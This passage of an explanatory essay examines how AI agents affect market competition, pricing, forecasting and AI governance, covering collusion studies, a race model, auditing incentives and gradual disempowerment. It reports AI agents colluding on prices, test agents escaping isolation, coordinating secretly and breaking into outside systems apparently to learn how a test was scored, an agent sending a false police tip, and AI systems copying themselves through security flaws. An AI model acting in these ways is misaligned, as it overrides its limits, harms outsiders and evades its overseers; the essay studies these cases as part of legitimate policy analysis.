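Prices also depend on choices a firm might make just to save money. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher market, where the goods are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. They first tested older kinds of learning program against each other. After ten million periods, prices were close to the competitive level in 25 of 28 pairings. But programs that couldn't work out what other prices would have earned took a median of about 600,000 periods to get there, or 68 years at one price an hour.

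Language models that received the full list of recent prices and chose a new price every period kept prices high even in this market. Prices fell towards the competitive level when the models received a summary every 25 periods and replied with a probability for each possible price. This arrangement is also cheaper to run because it uses the model less often. In some mixed markets, one agent kept returning to a high price while the other stayed just below it, and both charged well above cost.

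*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most earlier experiments paired nearly identical agents. Real firms use different models, instructions and data, and Bichler and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that such choices can weaken or break collusion. But real agents may also have more ways to coordinate than the experiments allow. Fish and colleagues mention a 2026 test by the company Andon Labs in which language models colluded by communicating with each other.

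### Traders who hold back

When traders collude, prices also become less accurate. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at 50 is worth 60. Each share they buy raises the price by 0.01, and they pay the final price for all of them. If they compete, each buys 333 shares, the price rises to 56.67, and each earns about 1,110. If they collude and each buys only 250, each earns 1,250, but the price rises only to 55, so it reflects less of what they know.

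Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that trading programs based on Q-learning can learn to collude in simulated markets without being told to and without communicating with each other. The programs earned more than they would have by competing, while prices became less accurate and it became harder for others to trade without moving the price. Grossman and Stiglitz showed that informed traders have to earn enough to pay for their research, but colluding traders can earn more than that.

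### Do efficient prices require P = NP?

Philip Maymin, of Fairfield University's business school, has published two theorems that relate prices and competition to a famous open problem in computer science, whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" that quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether every problem in NP is also in P. If it is, then whenever an answer is easy to check, it is also easy to find.

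Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but the question was still open in early December 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic had published separate proofs of a related conjecture in algebra, VP ≠ VNP, which does not imply that P ≠ NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson still felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*.

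Maymin (2010), in *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP*, defines an efficient market as one where prices already reflect all the information in past prices. He argues that this holds only if traders can find every profitable pattern quickly. Checking whether a given trading rule would have made money is easy, but finding the best rule on a limited budget can be hard.

Suppose a trader has 10 to spend. One asset costs 6 and will gain 7, and two others cost 5 each and will gain 5 each. The first gains the most per unit spent, but the trader does better buying the other two, which gain 10 together. With 100 assets there are about 10³⁰ combinations. Choosing the best combination within a budget is the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for every case of it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

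To prove the converse, Maymin describes how a market could solve logic puzzles. Each true-or-false variable becomes a security, and traders place orders in linked groups of three, so that filling one order cancels the other two. If the puzzle has a solution, an efficient market should find a way to fill one order in each group. Exchanges did not offer such orders across different securities when he wrote.

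The argument is weakest in its definition of "efficient". Economists usually mean that nobody can consistently beat the market with public information. Nobody can profit from a pattern that is too hard to find, so by this standard a market could be efficient *because* P ≠ NP. The theorem also concerns the hardest cases, and fast methods can get within 1 percent of the best answer to any knapsack problem. The Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) suggests that AI and other advances already provide most of the practical benefits that P = NP would bring, while encryption remains unbroken.

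Maymin predicts that markets become less efficient as data accumulates, because there are more patterns to search. As evidence, he cites the strategy of buying shares that had recently risen and selling those that had fallen, which returned −6.6 percent in 1927–1940, 3.7 percent in 1941–1965 and 5.1 percent in 1965–1989. This evidence covers only three periods, and much else changed between them.

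### Does competition require P ≠ NP?

In *Markets are competitive if and only if P ≠ NP*, Maymin (2026) argues that the computing power needed for efficient prices would also end competition. Firms that collude have to know when one of them cheats. If a firm's sales fall, a competitor may have secretly cut its price, or customers may just want less. With many products and many possible states of demand, telling these apart can be at least as hard as any problem in NP. If P = NP, firms could always detect cheating, punish it and keep prices high. If P ≠ NP, Maymin argues, cheating goes unnoticed and prices fall to the competitive level. Together, his theorems would imply that no market can be both efficient and competitive, and that AI moves markets towards collusion.

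The second half of the 2026 theorem depends on more than P ≠ NP, which implies only that some cases are hard. Maymin also assumes that no fast method can detect cheating in the given market noticeably better than a coin toss. He argues that this is true of nearly all markets of the kind he models. But he also shows that firms can partly collude if their method is right clearly more than half the time, and he thinks AI already does this in real markets. If so, his theorem does not apply to those markets.

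A more serious problem is that all firms in the model see one another's prices after every period. They could agree on one fixed list of prices, and any departure from it would be obvious, whatever had happened to demand. Finding the most profitable list might be hard, but firms could settle for a good one. In Maymin's proof that detection is hard, every firm charges a fixed price. Explaining the sales figures is hard, but firms don't need to explain them to spot a price cut. The proof therefore doesn't show that hard computation protects competition.

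His own example has the same flaw. Two firms have a cost of 1 per unit, and each sells

*a* − *p* + 0.5*r*

units on average, where *p* is its own price, *r* is the other firm's price, and *a* is 10 when demand is high and 4 when it is low. Maymin has them agree to charge 7 when demand is high and 4 when it is low, and says a firm that sees the other charge 5.5 may be unable to tell whether it cheated. But 5.5 is not an agreed price in either case, so the firm must have cheated.

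The prices in the example are also wrong. A firm earns the most by charging (*a* + 1 + 0.5*r*)/2, so the competitive price is (*a* + 1)/1.5.

| | Maymin's figures | Correct figures |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price, high and low demand | 5 and 2.5 | 7.33 and 3.33 |
| Collusive price, high and low demand | 7 and 4 | 10.5 and 4.5 |
| Average profit per firm if they compete | 12.5 | 22.8 |
| Average profit per firm if they collude | 22.5 | 25.6 |

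Colluding therefore raises profits by about an eighth, not 80 percent. Maymin's collusive price for high demand is also below the true competitive price. These errors do not affect the theorem, but they make collusion look much more tempting than it is in this market.

Maymin cites the petrol stations and the GPT-4 agents as early signs of the change he predicts. But the GPT-4 agents saw each other's prices and kept prices high without solving any hard problem. His warning that publishing more price data can help firms collude is plausible and doesn't depend on the theorem.

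### Prices that people cannot interpret

AI traders could make prices harder to interpret even if they don't collude. The Princeton economist Brunnermeier (2026) presented this argument to central bankers at Jackson Hole in August, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*. Economists usually study asymmetric information, where one person knows more facts than another but both think in the same terms. The seller of a used car may know that its brakes are worn, and the buyer would understand this if told. Brunnermeier describes a further problem, *asymmetric understanding*, in which one side can predict the other's behaviour but the other lacks the concepts to predict theirs. His example is a move the program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert commentators at first thought it was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game.

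To learn from a price, people need to know how other traders' information gets into it. Suppose a share rises from 50 to 55 because two traders have good news, as in the earlier example. If they are competing, they close two thirds of the gap between the old price and the true value, so the share is worth 57.5. If they are colluding, they close only half the gap, so the share is worth 60. An outsider who doesn't know how the traders behave cannot tell which value is right. With many AI traders whose strategies differ and keep changing, the outsider may not even be able to narrow the possibilities to a few.

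Brunnermeier warns that this could also make markets less stable. When a price drops for no visible reason, people will be less willing to buy, so the price may drop further. He presents this as a scenario to prepare for, not a forecast, and thinks the benefits of AI in finance will probably outweigh the risks.

The gap in understanding may also close with time, as it did when Go players worked out why AlphaGo's move was good. The economist Raghuram Rajan, in his *Discussion of Brunnermeier’s “Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance”*, asks whether human traders are any easier to explain, and points out that people will have AI to help them understand. Until the gap closes, it matters much more to people who treat a price as evidence than to those who treat it only as a cost.

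### When AI agents do the shopping

Customers can use AI agents too, which might increase competition, since an agent can compare far more offers than a person would. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested this in a simulated market where customers' agents deal with agents representing businesses such as restaurants. The best models came close to the best possible results, but only when the search system worked ideally, and they did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave businesses 10 to 30 times more advantage than offering better quality, and competition in a market like that would select for fast replies.

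Sellers can also learn to exploit such habits. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a study by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers independently learned complementary ways to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, leaving customers worse off. Because the platforms and sellers had no agreement, a regulator looking for a conspiracy would not find one.

### Many traders with the same model

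AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published by the forecasting site Metaculus, Ben Wilson reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by about 20 points. The news agency AFP reported that AI systems also took the top two places in the site's 2026 Metaculus Cup.

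A market full of good forecasters can still have a bad price if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose each of *n* traders has a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two traders' errors is ρ. The typical error of their average forecast is then

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

If 100 traders' estimates are each typically off by 10 percentage points (σ) and their errors are unrelated, the average estimate is typically off by only 1 point. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, the average is typically off by 7.1 points, about the same as the average of two independent traders. Adding more traders whose errors are equally correlated barely reduces the error of the average.

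The betting on rain corrected the price by moving money from worse forecasters to better ones, but this can't happen if everyone has the same belief. If that belief is wrong, a trader with a different model could profit from the mistake, and the larger the mistake, the larger the possible profit. This gives traders a reason to use different models, though someone who bets against everyone else may run out of money before being proved right.

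Traders who use the same model can still contribute different facts. A shipper's agent might know about a half-empty steamer, and a mining company's agent about a flooded mine. But the traders lose independent judgement about what the facts mean. In *Beyond the Sum*, Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino (2025) count perfect copying among the advantages of AI agents because a good strategy can spread at once, but a bad one can spread just as fast.

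Rajan suggests that such correlated behaviour may be the greatest danger, and gives the example of portfolio insurance in 1987. Many large investors followed similar rules for selling as prices fell. On 19 October their selling pushed prices down further, which triggered more selling, and American shares lost more than a fifth of their value in a day. Each investor's rule might have worked if few others had used it.

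We don't know how alike AI traders will be. Brunnermeier cites experiments by Anand and colleagues in which language models behaved less predictably and coordinated less than Q-learning programs. Rajan asked three companies' models to rewrite "Mary Had a Little Lamb" more elegantly and got three different poems. But models that write different poems could still make the same mistake about the value of a bank. A better test would be to give the models hundreds of forecasting questions and measure how often they are wrong in the same direction.

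## What competition between AI developers reveals and what it leaves unknown

By competing, AI developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI learn what their models can do, how cheaply they can run them and what people will pay for. Customers soon notice if code written by a model doesn't work, but they are much less likely to notice rare failures. Suppose a model does something harmful once in a million tasks. A customer who gives it 1,000 tasks has about a 0.1 percent chance of seeing the harm. If all its customers together give it a billion tasks, the developer could find about 1,000 cases by searching its records.

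### The case against central safety rules

In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, argued against government control of AI in City Journal's *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety*. He compares people who want governments to guarantee alignment with the planners of the calculation debate, who in his view treated society as a maths problem. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes a similar case at greater length, and it has four premises:

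1. Knowledge of a new technology's risks and benefits is scattered among many people, and much of it is tacit.
2. People gain this knowledge by trial and error.
3. Lawmakers don't have it and cannot collect it.
4. General laws, such as those on negligence and fraud, already deal with the harm that trials cause.

Dickinson illustrates the first premise with self-driving cars. To write good rules, lawmakers would need to understand the sensors, the roads and weather in each town, and how much risk the people there will accept. The premise is convincing for the many uses of AI, but less so for the rare failure described above, because most of the evidence is in one company's records. The obstacle in that case is secrecy, and a government can require the company to hand them over.

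The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, which Reason quotes. He argued that if people may not act until they know the outcome, they can't act at all, and existing dangers will go on causing harm. This is a good argument against demanding proof of safety in advance, but trial and error doesn't reveal every kind of harm. Dickinson notes that after a century of interest scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is bad for people, and he takes this as a warning to lawmakers. The disagreement also counts against his second premise. People have been drinking for thousands of years, yet no drinker can tell from experience whether a glass a day raises the risk of cancer. Researchers have to compare the records of many people to study the question.

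How much lawmakers need to know depends on the rule. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* correctly argues that no regulator knows "what AI should become", but a government doesn't need to know that to require a company to report any break-in by its models within three days. In a newspaper column quoted in the blog post *WSJ Opinion*, the economist Roland Fryer agrees that regulators always lack some information, and concludes that they should design rules that get companies to reveal what they know.

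Dickinson also warns that a law turns a guess into a rule that is hard to repeal, and that large companies will shape the rules to keep smaller ones out. Both dangers are greater when a rule prescribes a method than when it requires a report. Lawmakers can reduce the danger of locking in a bad guess by giving the law an expiry date. But a company with influence over lawmakers may also use that influence to block a rule that would protect the public.

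Thierer also asks whose values a government would impose. It would be alarming if officials chose the values of every AI model. But if officials don't choose them, a handful of developers will, which is hardly the dispersed decision-making that Hayek wanted. According to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, Thierer thinks experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat. Applying that exception requires someone to find out whether a technology poses such a threat.

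### What people learned from the break-ins of 2026

When a baker tries a new oven and it fails, she notices, she can recover, she pays for the ruined bread, and other bakers may hear about it. Trial and error works well under these four conditions. Break-ins by AI agents during 2026 only partly met them.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The non-profit evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on a message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. The failure taught developers something valuable about their tests that few people would have predicted from theory. Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems because a set-up mistake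 had connected a test to the internet. In October, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

These cases support Thierer and Dickinson's argument, since the companies found weaknesses through failure and changed their practices. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the break-ins also led Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to call for an industry-wide slowdown. Fortune reported in late September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped a test environment, which suggests that the company had not learned enough from the first escape.

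News of failures sometimes spread slowly. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government heard about it only in September, Information Age reported. In July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. For two or three months, other organisations could not protect themselves against a kind of failure that had already happened. A company has reasons to delay, because it suffers the bad publicity while its rivals share the benefit of the warning.

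Some of the harm also fell on outsiders. In November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards had foreseeably led to it, the Los Angeles Times reported. Dickinson prefers this kind of remedy, and if California wins, other developers will have a reason to be more careful. But a court can make a company pay only for harm that somebody has noticed and traced to the company, and only as much as the company can afford.

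People could learn from these failures because everyone could recover from them, but a catastrophe might leave nobody able to try again. A good record so far is weak evidence that the risk is small. If a company runs 50 trials, each with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance that it avoids one is about 60 percent.

### A race in which knowledge adds to the danger

Companies may also take risks they recognise, because a rival could get ahead while they are being careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

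A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A second number, μ, measures the importance of skill relative to cutting corners, and skill matters more when μ is large.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of finishing first rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds a risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

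*s* = μ / (*en*),

and if this is more than 1, the teams are completely safe. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ at 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent.

Now suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The leader is ahead of the second team by Δ, so the second team can win only by being less safe than the leader by more than Δ. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of

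*s* = Δ / *e*,

up to a maximum of 1. For example, if Δ is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which gives a payoff of 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, also 0.3, so the second team has nothing to gain by cutting corners. If the lead were only 0.1, the leader would choose 0.2, and there would be an 80 percent chance of disaster.

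In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and the less capable teams take more risk. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
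| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Disaster becomes more likely with more enmity and, usually, with more teams. Surprisingly, it also becomes more likely when teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, while a team that knows nothing can act only on its average prospects. The danger is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Full knowledge is usually more dangerous than private knowledge, where each team knows only its own capability, but it can be safer if skill matters little and enmity is low. When knowledge is private and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is then less likely to be one of the weak, reckless teams.

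The model leaves out discovery, since every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. Real developers disagree about the risks, and an optimistic one may take too little care without realizing it. The model also assumes a single race with one winner, in which care always slows a team down. If customers prefer safer AI, developers have less reason to skimp on safety. Still, scientists' hasty work on promising proteins is evidence that real races can lower quality. The model also shows that publishing rivals' progress can do harm even if it reveals no technical secrets.

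### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

In November 2026, outsiders got an unusually close look at one developer's progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on scores for unreleased models, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On tasks with clear goals, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's use of AI in its research probably caused most of the increase. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but was not confident that it would have found every one.

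Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the material could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said the information was removed because it was commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster.

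The second reason is serious, but outsiders can't tell how much of the removed material it covers, because the first reason would justify many of the same cuts. The race model doesn't settle the matter either. It concerns knowledge of who is ahead, and Anthropic let METR publish its pace but withheld its methods. The model implies that Anthropic has more room to be careful if rivals learn from the pace that it is far ahead, and less if they learn that they are close. The model also leaves out any government or public that could respond to the information.

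Even so, METR's access to Anthropic's data was useful, because an outsider reached a less comfortable conclusion from it than the company had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set itself as an early warning.

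Evidence about dangers may be easier to share than evidence about speed. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a trial assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies could act against their developers' wishes. Except where the report notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

### An agreement to slow down

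In the race model, the teams could all gain by agreeing to be careful. Suppose two teams don't know their own capabilities, and enmity and μ are both 1. Without an agreement, each team has a 50 percent chance of finishing first, with an AI that has a 50 percent chance of working, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both promise complete safety and keep the promise, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. But a team that secretly cuts its safety to 0.82 raises its chance of finishing first to 66 percent and its expected payoff to about 0.54, so the teams need some way to check that the promise is kept.

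Four chatbot subscribers think such a promise is illegal. On 18 September 2026 they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. As evidence they cite Amodei's essay of 12 September, the replies that other AI leaders posted the same day, and a July statement in which senior employees of several companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs don't object if a company slows down on its own.

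That statement is awkward for the plaintiffs' argument because, if it is right, competition prevents the one kind of restraint they accept. But their suspicion is reasonable, since companies that agree to release products later may just be protecting their profits. An agreement on which tests a model must pass before release would look less like a cartel than an agreement on release dates would. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said companies need not wait for one. The court has not decided whether there was an agreement. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case.

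Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies also sought a broad exemption from antitrust law. In calling the bid "moat-digging", the administration expressed the same worry as Dickinson, that large firms use safety to keep out small ones. An agreement would also leave out some competitors. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* notes that Amodei wanted to widen America's lead over China, and that Chinese state media objected. In the race model, a longer lead lets the leader be more careful, but trying to hold a rival back may increase the enmity between them.

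A law that binds every developer would avoid the antitrust problem, but Thierer and Dickinson oppose special rules for AI. People who reject both such laws and private agreements have to rely mainly on general liability law to make developers careful.

### Making rivalry work for oversight

Liability can use competition to raise standards. Dickinson describes a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of all the humans and machines that do the same task. Suppose human drivers cause ten accidents per million miles and the best AI causes four. While the best AI does a fifth of the driving, the average is 8.8, so a company whose AI causes seven meets the standard. Once the best AI does nine tenths of the driving, the average is 4.6, and the same company has to improve or pay damages, even if nobody in government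 knows how to build a safer car.

This works for accidents, which happen often enough to be counted, but it works badly for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. A firm worth 100 billion that could cause a trillion in damage stands to lose at most a tenth of that amount.

Compulsory insurance would help by making companies pay for some of the risk in advance. If an insurer thinks a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing 500 million in damage, it will charge at least 5 million a year. If better security would halve that chance, installing it would save the developer about 2.5 million a year in premiums. The premium passes on information about danger much as the price of tin passes on information about scarcity. But an insurer that covers only the first 500 million has no reason to charge for damage beyond that, and it has little to base its estimate on if the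 disaster has never happened. Governments would still have to deal with the largest risks in some other way.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market for regulation in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set a required result, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that can achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one. The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods of oversight, so officials would not have to choose the methods. This answers much of Dickinson's third premise. But the government must still be able to tell whether a private regulator is achieving the result, which is hard when the goal is to prevent a rare disaster.

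The United States is trying a looser arrangement. Under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check.

### Why an auditor might be lenient

Competition among overseers improves oversight only if the careful ones win business. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, the careful ones may lose business instead. Suppose an auditor earns 2 million a year from a developer that will switch to a competitor if the auditor reports a serious fault. If the auditor keeps quiet, there is a 10 percent chance that the fault comes to light and costs the auditor 5 million. The auditor therefore loses 0.5 million on average by keeping quiet, compared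 with 2 million by reporting the fault. More auditors would make this worse, because the developer could more easily find a lenient one.

The figures change if a public body assigns the auditors and pays them from a fee on all developers. An auditor then loses nothing by reporting honestly, but still loses 0.5 million by staying silent. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested such a reform on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. An AI model's intentions are much harder to measure than pollution, but the auditors' incentives are similar.

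Insurers could also hire the auditors. An insurer loses money if an auditor misses a fault, so it would want the auditor to be strict, at least about the damage its policy covers.

Auditors also need access. METR could examine Anthropic only because Anthropic invited it, and an evaluator that depends on invitations has a reason to avoid displeasing the developer. METR still published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, but if a law guaranteed access, such audits would depend less on the evaluator's courage and the developer's goodwill.

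Whoever chooses the auditors needs to know which ones are good, and years without a disaster won't show that. A public body could test them by hiding, say, 20 faults in a model and giving each auditor a copy. If one auditor finds 15 and another finds six, insurers and governments have a reason to prefer the first. Auditors might learn to find only the kinds of fault that testers think to hide, so the public body could also have a second auditor check some real models and pay it for every serious fault the first auditor missed.

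## Whether people can steer a competitive process that favours AI

Liability, insurance and independent audits work only while governments and customers have the power to insist on them. Several writers argue that competition could gradually take this power away. They argue that people could lose control over where the economy is going even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

The American blogger Scott Alexander gave a well-known early version of this argument in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. When people compete hard enough for one thing, anyone who sacrifices something else to get more of it pulls ahead, and the others have to make the same sacrifice or lose. Once everyone has made it, nobody is ahead and whatever they sacrificed is gone.

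In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch applied similar reasoning to AI in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It tells stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine causes it. In his "production web", automated companies trade with one another until they no longer need people as workers or customers, and so have no business reason to protect them. The companies would still have shareholders who don't want to die, but those shareholders would have to act together, which the two ferry companies failed to do, because a shareholder who tells only her own company to slow down loses money and changes little.

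### Two firms, with and without human review

Suppose two equally large firms reinvest all their profits. In the first, people review every important decision that AI makes, and the firm grows by 5 percent a year. The second lets AI act without review and grows by 8 percent. After *t* years, the second firm is

(1.08 / 1.05)^*t*

times as large as the first, which makes it twice as large after about 25 years. If it grew by 25 percent a year, this would take only about four years.

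In the slower case, the firm with review has more than tripled in size by year 25, so its owners may not feel that anything is wrong. But its share of the two firms' business has dropped from a half to a third. As in the replicator equation, its share falls even if neither firm changes its methods. In practice, its managers would probably copy the other firm, and review would disappear sooner.

The growth rates are invented, and review could also help a firm by preventing expensive mistakes, though managers may not see that benefit. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects people to check an AI's work carefully at first, then stop to save money after months or years without finding an error. It is reasonable to stop checking for common errors at that point, but not for rare disasters.

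### Who does the selecting

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection could become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps something spread at the expense of others, even without any intent to harm. A liver fluke, for example, spreads by making an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant.

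Hendrycks uses three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. AI development meets all of them, but so far people have done most of the selecting:

1. **Variation:** AI systems differ from one another. People create most of the differences, because companies, armies and private users want systems adapted to their own needs.
2. **Retention:** New systems resemble earlier ones. Developers decide what to keep when they reuse code, data and training methods, although AI systems can also imitate or help design one another.
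3. **Differential fitness:** Some systems spread more than others. Customers and managers mostly decide this when they choose which to buy and which to switch off.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object that dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet breeders have produced many gentle, obedient dogs by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy, Boudry and Friederich consider AI domesticated and expect selection to favour whatever people want. They admit that this doesn't make AI safe, since some people want fighting dogs and armies want weapons.

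However, people can spread a trait that nobody wants. Hendrycks compares an AI agent that is easy to switch off with one that is hard to switch off because a company relies on it in its daily work. Suppose a company starts with equal numbers of each. Every year its managers drop 20 percent of the first kind and 10 percent of the second, and replace them with copies of the remaining agents, in proportion to how many of each kind are left. After ten years, about 76 percent of the agents are hard to switch off, a result that nobody chose even though people made every decision. Darwin called a similar process in farming "unconscious selection", and Boudry and Friederich place it between deliberate breeding and natural selection.

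So the comparison with dogs shows that competition need not produce selfish AI, but it doesn't show that control over copying is enough to prevent it. Breeders can see whether a dog bites, but the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels doubt that people can judge AI as easily. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) points out that tests of complex AI systems show only how the systems behave, and may miss rare catastrophic failures.

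Both sides agree that the danger would be much greater if AI systems competed and copied themselves without supervision. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry compares this to a domestic animal going feral. He notes that anything that evolves to survive attempts to destroy it is hard to get rid of, but thinks AI is further from this point than Müller and his co-authors suggest. They reply that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have exploited security flaws to do so without permission, though they accept that this isn't yet evolution. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, so that regulators can tell when a system's ability to evolve makes it necessary to control its copying.

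### Why institutions serve people

Even a perfectly obedient AI could weaken people's position by doing their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and because they cannot function without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

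In the United States, pay for labour comes to about 60 percent of national output, and consumer spending to about 70 percent. Firms pay people because they need their work, and this gives people money to spend on what they want, so firms make it. If AI does the work, most of this money will stop going to workers unless somebody redistributes it. Firms would then have less reason to make things for them, as they had no reason to make medicine for the 16,000 patients who couldn't pay.

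Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI profits to a rentier state, which gets its income from sources such as oil and depends less on its citizens. If AI also did the work of the police, the government would have less reason to fear protests.

Ideas have also depended on people to spread them. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which limits the harm it can do. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat much of what people read, an idea could keep spreading however much it harmed them.

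In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer but control a shrinking part of the economy, like the owners of the firm with review. In the worse one, businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford necessities even though the economy is very wealthy.

The evidence from oil states is mixed. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, claims that most people in states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Norway has stayed democratic despite its large oil revenues, but it was already a democracy when it found oil. Its example suggests good institutions can survive such income if they are in place first.

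Pensioners are another partial exception. They do little paid work, but keep a lot of influence in many democracies because they vote. However, they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and they depend on human officials to count their votes and pay their pensions.

Owning shares in AI companies might also protect people. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's counterexample of the English landowners, who were rich and powerful at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Most people today own far less than those landowners did.

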